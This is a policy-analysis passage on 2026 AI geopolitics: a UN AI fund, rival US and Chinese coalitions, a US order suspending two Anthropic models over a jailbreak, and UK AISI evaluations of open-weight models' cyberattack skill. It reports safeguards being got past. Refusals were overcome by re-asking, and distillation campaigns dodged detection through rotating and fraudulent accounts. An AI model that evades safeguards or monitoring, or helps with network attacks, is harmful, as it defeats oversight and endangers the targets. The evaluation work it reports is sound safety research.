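At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. It would pay for skills, data, affordable compute and local AI industries in developing countries. Guterres had set out the idea in a July 2025 report on voluntary financing, which UN members had requested in the Global Digital Compact. According to South Centre, the aim is to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" and a national strategy for using it. Contributions from governments and donors would be voluntary, and the fund was still a proposal when South Centre described it in May 2026.

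GPU time alone would use little of that money. Shikoh Gitau, the Kenyan executive who estimates that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, expects the need to reach 7.5 million within three years. That larger amount would cost about $9 million at India's average price, or 0.3 per cent of the proposed fund. Her estimate is probably low, and few African buyers could get the Indian price. But she found that having a specific figure helped her negotiate, and she was discussing 1.5 million GPU-hours with the UN Development Programme and Italy.

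In Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, speakers proposed that countries buy compute together through an alliance modelled on Gavi, which negotiates vaccine purchases for poorer countries. They noted that Brazil has 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power. Unlike Gavi's vaccines, which a child needs only a few times, chips are needed for as long as an AI service runs, so a compute alliance would have to keep raising money.

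China has set up a World Data Organization in Beijing for data governance, the rules on who may use data and how. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, presents the organization as the data counterpart to WAICO, the AI cooperation body in Shanghai. SESEC does not mention any datasets that members could download, so the organization is not an international version of AIKosh.

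Shared rules can matter as much as shared datasets, because countries that agree on formats and access conditions can combine their data more easily. But whoever writes the rules can favour its own companies. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will respect its members' different approaches or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. The same question applies to the Beijing organisation.

### Who profits from pooled language data

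Publishing a dataset gives everyone the right to use it, but some users are better able to do so than others. At a session in New Delhi, the Indian startup founder Yasha Khandelwal said that open resources were making it easier for local developers to start, but that large technology companies still gained disproportionately because they had more resources. Gimpel and Taneja (2026), who work for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, reported her remarks. Before it certifies an AI system, the alliance requires open training data, compliance with privacy law and steps to prevent harm. These rules make the system easier to trust, but they don't require anyone to share the profits, and large companies can train on the published data too.

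Chandrasekhar and Ávila argue that a true commons also gives its contributors a say in how others use it. They suggest data trusts and cooperatives, which would hold data for a community, negotiate with companies and check that users respect the licence. They also point to Wikipedia, which charges AI companies for a convenient data feed while leaving the articles free for anyone to copy. This raises money only if companies would rather pay for the feed than collect the text themselves.

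Charging for datasets may lead companies to leave out small languages if few of their speakers can pay for AI products. Supporters of free release can also argue that a dataset is not used up when a foreign company trains on it, so a local company can still build something better suited to its users. That argument is strongest where local companies can afford compute, which is a reason to fund data and chips together.

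### Whether "diffusion" leaves countries as customers

The organisers called their approach "democratic diffusion". In a co-written article, Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, contrasted it with the concentration of resources, according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. The Ash Center found that people used the word "diffusion" everywhere without settling its meaning. It could refer to the number of people using AI tools, the number of local businesses building on them or the share of the economy that AI reaches. A country could do well on the first measure by giving everyone a subscription to a foreign chatbot.

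Vilas Dhar, whose foundation helps to fund Current AI, compared diffusion to trickle-down economics, the idea that wealth at the top eventually reaches everyone else. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, feared that developing countries would become testing grounds for other countries' models, and that the push for adoption would take money from health and education. Her remarks are in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026).

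Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) defends the emphasis on diffusion, arguing that a general-purpose technology produces long-term economic gains through wide use. Few countries make their own turbines, but all benefit from electricity. The comparison does not fully answer Dhar and Kapoor, since a country that only buys AI has less control over prices and what the systems can do. Open models and data reduce that dependence, which is why Takshashila welcomed the declaration's mention of both diffusion and open source.

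### The consent of communities

A government can have the legal right to publish recordings of its citizens' speech even if the speakers never expected a company to train AI models on them. Garg said that data shared through Maitri would respect national laws, but complying with those laws does not ensure that the speakers consented to this use.

Karen Hao, a journalist on the same panel as Kapoor, described an alternative. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, consulted its community before building a speech-recognition model, obtained consent to use the recordings and designed the model to help revive the Māori language. Hao's other example was BigScience, in which more than 1,000 researchers from 70 countries built an open multilingual model. They documented how they chose the data, and they arranged for the cultural institutions that supplied it to benefit.

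Consent of this kind is hard to combine with full openness. Standard open licences allow use for any purpose, while a community may agree only to education or language revival. As with model weights, nobody can recall the copies if the community changes its mind. A data trust could instead approve users one at a time, but this would exclude people who would have done something useful with the data had they not needed permission. Singh and colleagues want governments to fund the work that comes before any dataset by supporting the communities that write, record and digitise their languages. This would at least give those communities a say in what others collect.

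### Sharing safety tools and sharing what they find

Governments can agree more easily to publish safety tests in the Trusted AI Commons than to publish the results, which might reveal that a company's product is unsafe or show an attacker how to misuse it. The international network of safety institutes has likewise agreed on methods but not on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities.

There are good reasons to keep some results private until the developer has fixed the problem, but while they are private, a health ministry in another country may buy the faulty system. One of the Carnegie India essays suggests that Switzerland, as host of the 2027 summit, start talks on an institution to audit models for every country, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would have to agree on who sees the results, a decision the Trusted AI Commons can avoid by sharing only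 tools.

Closed models would be harder to audit this way than open-weight ones, because the developer can change the system after the test and the terms of service may restrict what outsiders can try.

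## June and July 2026, when access to American models was cut and two coalitions formed

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reported that the models returned on 1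 July.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them too. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government did not set out its evidence.

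The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a law to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so, based on technical facts.

At earlier summits, losing access to a foreign model had been a hypothetical danger. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had argued in New Delhi that governments and hospitals need to control the off switch for the AI they depend on. Four months later, the US government cut off American models without warning, and customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

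An order like this works only on a closed model. A ministry running a downloaded open-weight model would have noticed no change on 12 June, whatever the developer's country. An open-weight model would also fail the standard that Anthropic complained about, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The same government had promoted open models since July 2025, so it probably did not intend to apply that standard to every release, and may have meant it only for the most capable models.

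American customers lost the models too, which gave the government a reason to end the suspension quickly. It may not have that reason next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of AI users. With such controls, a developer could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, and a similar order would harm the United States much less.

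### What the G7 leaders agreed in Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the shutdown made technological sovereignty a leading topic of their discussions. The Évian summit was the first G7 summit where the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for a working session.

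The National counted 12 technology executives among those invited. President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei met separately with President Macron. Mensch, Alexandr Wang of Meta and a founder of India's Sarvam AI also attended. Every G7 country had at least one company represented, which Bitter takes as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

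The Europeans mainly asked for access. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that Europe and the United States had a "mutual interest" in Europeans using the best models safely, because their financial systems are connected. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for close coordination with Washington but added that Europe had to catch up. Not every European executive objected to the order. Uljan Sharka, who runs the AI company Domyn, thought Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising how good its models were at finding software flaws.

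The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give non-American users access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies. Supporters wanted the models for cyber defence, and diplomats argued that allies should exchange their innovations to stay ahead of China. Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks.

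The leaders' economic statement includes none of this. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the G7 leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, including for banks, productivity and jobs. They also ask a group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The statement does not mention open models, access to closed ones or the order of 12 June. The leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

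Bitter also quotes a commitment in another summit text to share data and develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. This resembles what the network of AI safety institutes already does, and it would help a government judge a model but not obtain one.

A trusted-partners scheme would make a sudden loss of access less likely for those on the list, but they would still depend on the American government, which could remove them as quickly as it had stopped access for everyone. An open-weight model gives its user more secure access, but choosing one in June 2026 meant accepting lower capability. The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 1 July solved the immediate problem, but the leaders had agreed no published terms for dealing with another loss of access.

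Bitter argues that G7 members are pursuing independence while also cooperating, and cites the EU's InvestAI programme as an example. Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris 16 months before the order, so it reflects a longstanding worry about dependence rather than a response to the shutdown.

### The American coalition and its statement on AI

Eight days after Évian, the United States gathered a larger group in Washington for the second summit of Pax Silica, its alliance for securing the supply of chips and minerals. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that 35 countries and regions, including Japan, signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the meeting on 25 and 26 June. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) dates the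 statement to 25 June.

News reports call this document the "AI Opportunity Statement" and say it has 35 signatories. It is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains, which seven countries signed in December 2025 and which had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026). Bahrain, for example, signed the AI statement without belonging to Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department released the full list of signatories on 26 June. Published accounts differ on whether the 35 include the United States. The Japanese ministry gives 35 as the total, while some reports say the United States signed with 35 others.

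The text, which the Japanese ministry published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about a page long and mentions open models once. The signatories "intend to work together" on data centres, access to compute and innovation in "trusted AI models—including both open and closed-source models". The statement treats the two kinds of model equally, as the White House's 2025 action plan did by leaving the choice to developers. It goes a little further than the New Delhi declaration, which mentioned open-source applications but not models.

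The signatories do not define "trusted". Pax Silica exists to reduce dependence on suppliers its members consider unreliable, so the US government would probably not count a Chinese open-weight model as trusted. But the statement does not name China, so a signatory could run Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers, test it and decide it was trustworthy enough.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off when the partners signed the statement. The signatories want to "expand access to AI compute" but do not mention access to frontier models, so the statement did not create the scheme that the Europeans had discussed in Évian. It also does not contain a budget or the word "safety". The signatories use mild verbs: "aim", "seek", "plan", "endeavor" and "explore".

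Much of the wording comes from an agreement of the same name that India and the United States signed during the New Delhi summit. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, wrote in a post quoted by ANI that in the earlier agreement the two countries "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulation that favours innovation, and want companies to "scale rapidly". In the June version, the signatories "support the adoption" of such policies, and the word "rapidly" no longer appears. The softer wording would have made it easier for governments with stricter laws to sign.

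Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Because Canada is left out, Pax Silica cannot simply take over the G7's discussion about access to models.

### The first UN Global Dialogue

Ten days after the Washington summit, governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The American delegation warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese delegation presented China's cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

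China's argument had become more persuasive since the previous summer, because the United States had just shown that it could withdraw a closed model worldwide, and nobody could withdraw the weights Chinese companies had published. But "public good" describes the copies already in circulation better than future supply, because a Chinese company can keep its next model closed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted billions of people without access to AI to get more opportunities, and said any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes calls from governments, companies and academics to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit, asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, which would give companies,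 researchers and civil society a real part alongside governments (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

The UN's scientific panel presented its first annual report, which covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its members had prepared it in three months. One member, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that computing infrastructure and frontier models are so unevenly distributed that developing countries often lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety or set standards. He thought that AI agents were widening the gap, and that open-source AI offered these countries a way to build technology that suits local needs.

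Song was speaking as one expert, and the panel's other members may not all favour open models. He also praised China's own training programmes. His point about testing still holds, and it complicates the case for openness. Anyone may examine an open-weight model, but this is of little use to a country without trained evaluators. It needs staff and computing time to check a downloaded model for the failures that matter locally.

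### China's new organisation

On 17 June, the last day of the Évian summit, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this invitation with the G7's debate about which partners to trust.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave WAICO some standing but did not make it part of the UN.

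The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists South Africa and Algeria. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight brought the total to 37. By November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), so at least one more must have joined in between.

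The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems from different countries work together and support an open-source ecosystem, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). RCC is a regional communications body whose members include six of the founders. China's official summary of the agreement does not mention open source. Supporting an open-source ecosystem does not oblige any member to publish a model's weights, because an ecosystem can consist of software tools, training and developer communities.

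Neither summary describes a power to inspect companies or impose rules on members. Work on standards could still have a large effect, especially if Chinese companies help write them.

The official summary also contains no voting rules, membership fees or budget. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, four months after the signing, when WAICO had yet to begin most of its work. The spokesman presented ratification as China taking the lead as host, and said China would now promote the organisation's "physical operation", focusing on practical cooperation and training in developing countries.

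### Xi's pledges and warnings

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing. According to the official readout, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), he said open-source AI offers a "rare historic opportunity". He warned that unequal access could create new injustices between rich and poor countries. Moonshot AI presented its open-weight model Kimi K3 at the same conference.

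He made three pledges to developing countries for the next five years:

- 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars.
- AI cooperation centres with the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the Latin American group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
- An AI system for weather warnings, called MAZU, in 30 countries.

These are promises by China and do not amount to a budget for WAICO. They are more specific than anything in China's 2025 action plan, and other governments can check whether China delivers them. They are also modest. The 1,000 course places a year would average about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 founding members, and China offered them to developing countries in general, not only to members. None of the pledges is for computing power, which many of these countries need to train a model or run a large one.

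Xi said more about severe risks than governments did in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. He wanted humans to supervise AI systems at all times, and called for early warnings and emergency responses in case autonomous systems escape human control. He also asked countries not to stretch the concept of national security or put one country's security above another's. Many observers took this as criticism of American export controls, though he did not name the United States.

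His support for open release is hard to reconcile with his emergency measures. A developer can switch off a dangerous closed model, as Anthropic did within hours of the order in June, but nobody could switch off every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

Three Brazilian ministries explained the government's reasons for joining WAICO in a statement. They expected the organisation to narrow gaps in access to AI and to give members a place to coordinate their strategies, share good practice and do scientific work together, including on open-source systems. Brazil has good reason to want this because it has many users and very little computing power of its own. The ministries did not present membership as choosing China over the United States.

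### How far the two groups overlap

| | AI Opportunity Partnership | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| First signed | 25 June 2026, Washington | 16 July 2026, Shanghai |
| Signatories | 35 | 29 at first, 38 by November |
| Legal form | Non-binding statement | Agreement founding an organisation |
| Open models | "Both open and closed-source models", if trusted | Support for an open-source ecosystem |
| Safety | "Secure and trusted" AI, no mention of severe risks | Safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among its aims |
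| Money | None stated | None in the official summary |

When WAICO's first members signed, Kazakhstan was the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica, a person familiar with the Trump administration's position told Reuters. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for Kazakhstan in Washington and, three weeks later, in Shanghai. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) described joining Pax Silica as entry into an international technology alliance.

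That count predates the nine later additions to WAICO. None of the eight countries that joined WAICO at the end of July is among the Pax Silica members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but the overlap may still have grown, because some countries signed the AI statement without joining Pax Silica.

In August, Reuters saw an undated State Department draft of a letter to the 35 signatories. *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a country that joins the Chinese organisation will lose its place in the American one. The final policy may be milder, but this condition would still be unusual for a non-binding statement that does not mention China.

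Members of both BRICS and ASEAN are split between the Chinese and American coalitions. In BRICS, Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia and Iran joined WAICO with China, while India and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica. In ASEAN, Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam are in WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had gained ground with South-East Asian countries in building AI capacity, and that it "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race.

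The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) accurately describes the two coalitions' membership, but their positions on releasing models are much closer. Both favour open models in general terms, and neither requires its members to publish any. They disagree mainly about whose technology other countries should build on.

The threat of expulsion also has little force for open-weight models. The United States can exclude a WAICO member from its investment schemes, refuse it advanced chips and order American companies to cut off its access to closed models, but it has no practical way to stop that country from downloading weights that an American company has published. Kazakhstan could leave either group and still run open models from both sides, if it had the chips.

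## Open-weight models as a security dispute, July to December 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that people see). It also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, in a broader ranking of text models, and cost 40 per cent less.

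The headline was exaggerated. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reported that Moonshot itself accepted that K3 performed worse overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 was close to the frontier, and anyone would be able to download it within days.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own chips. On 27 July Willison found seven of them already offering it through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Such hosting weakens the protection that very large models get from their size, since customers need only an account, not the hardware to run the model.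 A hosting company can still watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this to users who run the model on their own machines.

In Washington, K3 was used to argue against regulation. David Sacks, who had given up his title as President Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council, warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Security officials were more worried about what people could do with such a model.

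### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. The paper estimated how long defenders had before similar abilities became available without the same safeguards.

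The institute tested each open-weight model, found a leading closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, which ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The other was a set of simulated computer networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

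| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI (June 2026) | Separate tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None found, but worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

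The institute's headline gap of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier. Even so, the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute's other figures are similar but measure different things. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general gap at four to eight months. In early June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said open models might be five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

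The July estimate covers only cyber skills, so it does not show how far open models trail in other areas, such as biology. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-run bank. When a model got stuck, the testers could not always tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The institute also did not tune its methods to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

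Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

Kimi K3 came out too late for the estimate. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the promised release of the weights. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best models did so 20 times on average.

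K3 was the strongest open model in these tests but still well behind the frontier. The institutes did not estimate how many months behind it was, and its overall score rests on a single benchmark. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

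If one success in ten reflects a true rate of 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might reveal the attacker before one succeeds.

Low prices also make it easier to repeat an attack, though repetition helps only if the cheaper model can sometimes complete it. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 71 DeepSeek runs would cost as much as one Opus run.

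### What a lead of a few months is worth

If the lag holds, a government that reserved a dangerous closed model for security teams at banks, hospitals and software companies would give them perhaps four to seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a comparable model. After that, attackers would use the open model, and the restriction would mainly affect customers who obey it. Restricting closed models therefore makes more sense as a temporary measure than as a permanent policy, and only if defenders use the time to repair flaws.

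Under the American order of June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer for 19 days, so defenders lost access too.

Lawfare is more pessimistic about restrictions. It interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an acknowledgement that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. It argues that freely available models are already "extremely useful" for organising attacks. That is a good reason for every organisation to improve its defences now, but delaying attackers' access to stronger models may still be worthwhile, because a model that finds flaws reliably is more dangerous than one that succeeds occasionally.

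The lag is also an unreliable way to predict when open models will catch up, since a large advance may take longer to copy than a small one. Adding four to seven months to the April releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would put an open equivalent between August and November 2026. But the institute warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and K3 was still far behind in July.

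Government policy can also change the measured lag. If officials delay a closed model's release by two months, that lag shrinks by two months even though open developers have not become faster. If those developers learn from the closed model's answers, the delay could also slow them down. The next dispute was about how much they depend on those answers.

### The distillation accusations

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 to build K3. Distillation, training a model on another's outputs, is a common technique. Kratsios objected to doing it secretly and on a large scale, but said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. He said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also claimed that the company had used advanced NVIDIA servers,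 either newly acquired or located in Thailand. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew K3 had been distilled.

China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, the day the weights came out. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and American behaviour "hegemonic". The ministry argued that American and Chinese models were released so close together that there was little room for copying. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

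The argument about timing has some merit for K3. Fable 5 came out in June and was switched off from 12 June to 1 July, so it was available for less than four weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could not have built a model of that size from Fable's answers in that time, but it could have trained most of K3 by other means and used Fable's answers near the end to improve particular skills. The public cannot check either account because Moonshot has not published K3's training data.

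On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA widened the accusation to six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models and that the Chinese leadership tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also disputed the famous $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's model, because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

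The agencies' allegations were more detailed than Kratsios's, but they were still one government's case against another country's companies. Stronger evidence that the practice is widespread came from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. The report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The documents are strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but they do not prove that K3 depended on Fable 5.

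American AI companies have difficulty objecting when others train models on their chatbots' answers, because they defend their own training on copyrighted work without permission, over which artists, authors and news organisations are suing them. Their complaint about deception is clearer. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with its models over six weeks. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

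The security argument is that distillation can copy dangerous skills along with useful ones. Piyush Sharma, who runs a cybersecurity company, told CyberScoop that copying how a model reasons about software weaknesses also copies its ability to analyse them. If the new developer then publishes the weights, no company controls access any longer. A congressional inquiry announced in April covers the "redistribution of those stolen capabilities as open-weight models". The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) raised the longer-term concern that, because models are beginning to help with AI research, a Chinese company that catches up through distillation might then advance faster by itself.

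Closed developers can respond without asking anyone to restrict open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories to extract the model's reasoning, separated newer models from older ones, and built a system to detect bulk extraction. It also began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic reported that these steps had cut the reasoning text people could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, but had also reduced its revenue and caused some disruption for honest customers. Sacks suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent.

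There are signs that the American safeguards work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because the safeguards had become more effective. Z.AI did not immediately comment. The company still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, which it says matches models about three or four times as large.

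If the source is right, the gap between open and closed models may widen again in 2027. This would also suggest that some of the earlier narrowing came from distillation, though it would not show how much.

### What APEC ministers agreed in Chengdu

The day after Kratsios's accusation, American and Chinese ministers backed open-source AI in the same statement. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's digital and AI meeting in Chengdu on 23 July. In paragraph 15 of the meeting's statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers "note the important role of trusted open-source approaches" and encourage governments to back "open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". They also encourage cooperation with open-source communities.

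The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported that 21 economies had signed the statement. The published text has no signatures, and APEC describes it as a consensus of the ministers. Li called it the first APEC statement on AI to secure cooperation on open source at ministerial level.

The ministers' text is not binding. They "note" and "encourage", and they acknowledge that members have "different approaches" to AI policy. The text provides no money for open models, does not require anyone to publish one, and does not promise to admit another country's models to the market. But it refers explicitly to models, which the New Delhi declaration in February did not, and it attaches a security condition that the Paris and New Delhi texts lacked.

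The ministers do not define their condition of "strong security assurance" or name anyone to judge it. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought the phrase would help governments that were nervous about open models but willing to test them first. She saw the debate shifting from open versus closed models to whose technology regulators and businesses trust.

An open-weight developer cannot fully meet a strict reading of the wording, because someone else controls the deployment. Assurance "through" deployment would have to come from the hospital, bank or hosting company that runs the model. On the day of the statement, the British and American institutes published their finding that K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyberattacks. The statement does not make clear whether K3 qualifies for support.

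The ministers also ask governments to respect intellectual property rights. The United States and China could both support this request without changing their positions. The United States could cite it to reject a model it believes a company distilled through stolen access, while China could reply that nobody has proved any theft. A separate APEC forum repeated the request the next day in the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

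### The companies' letter and its critics

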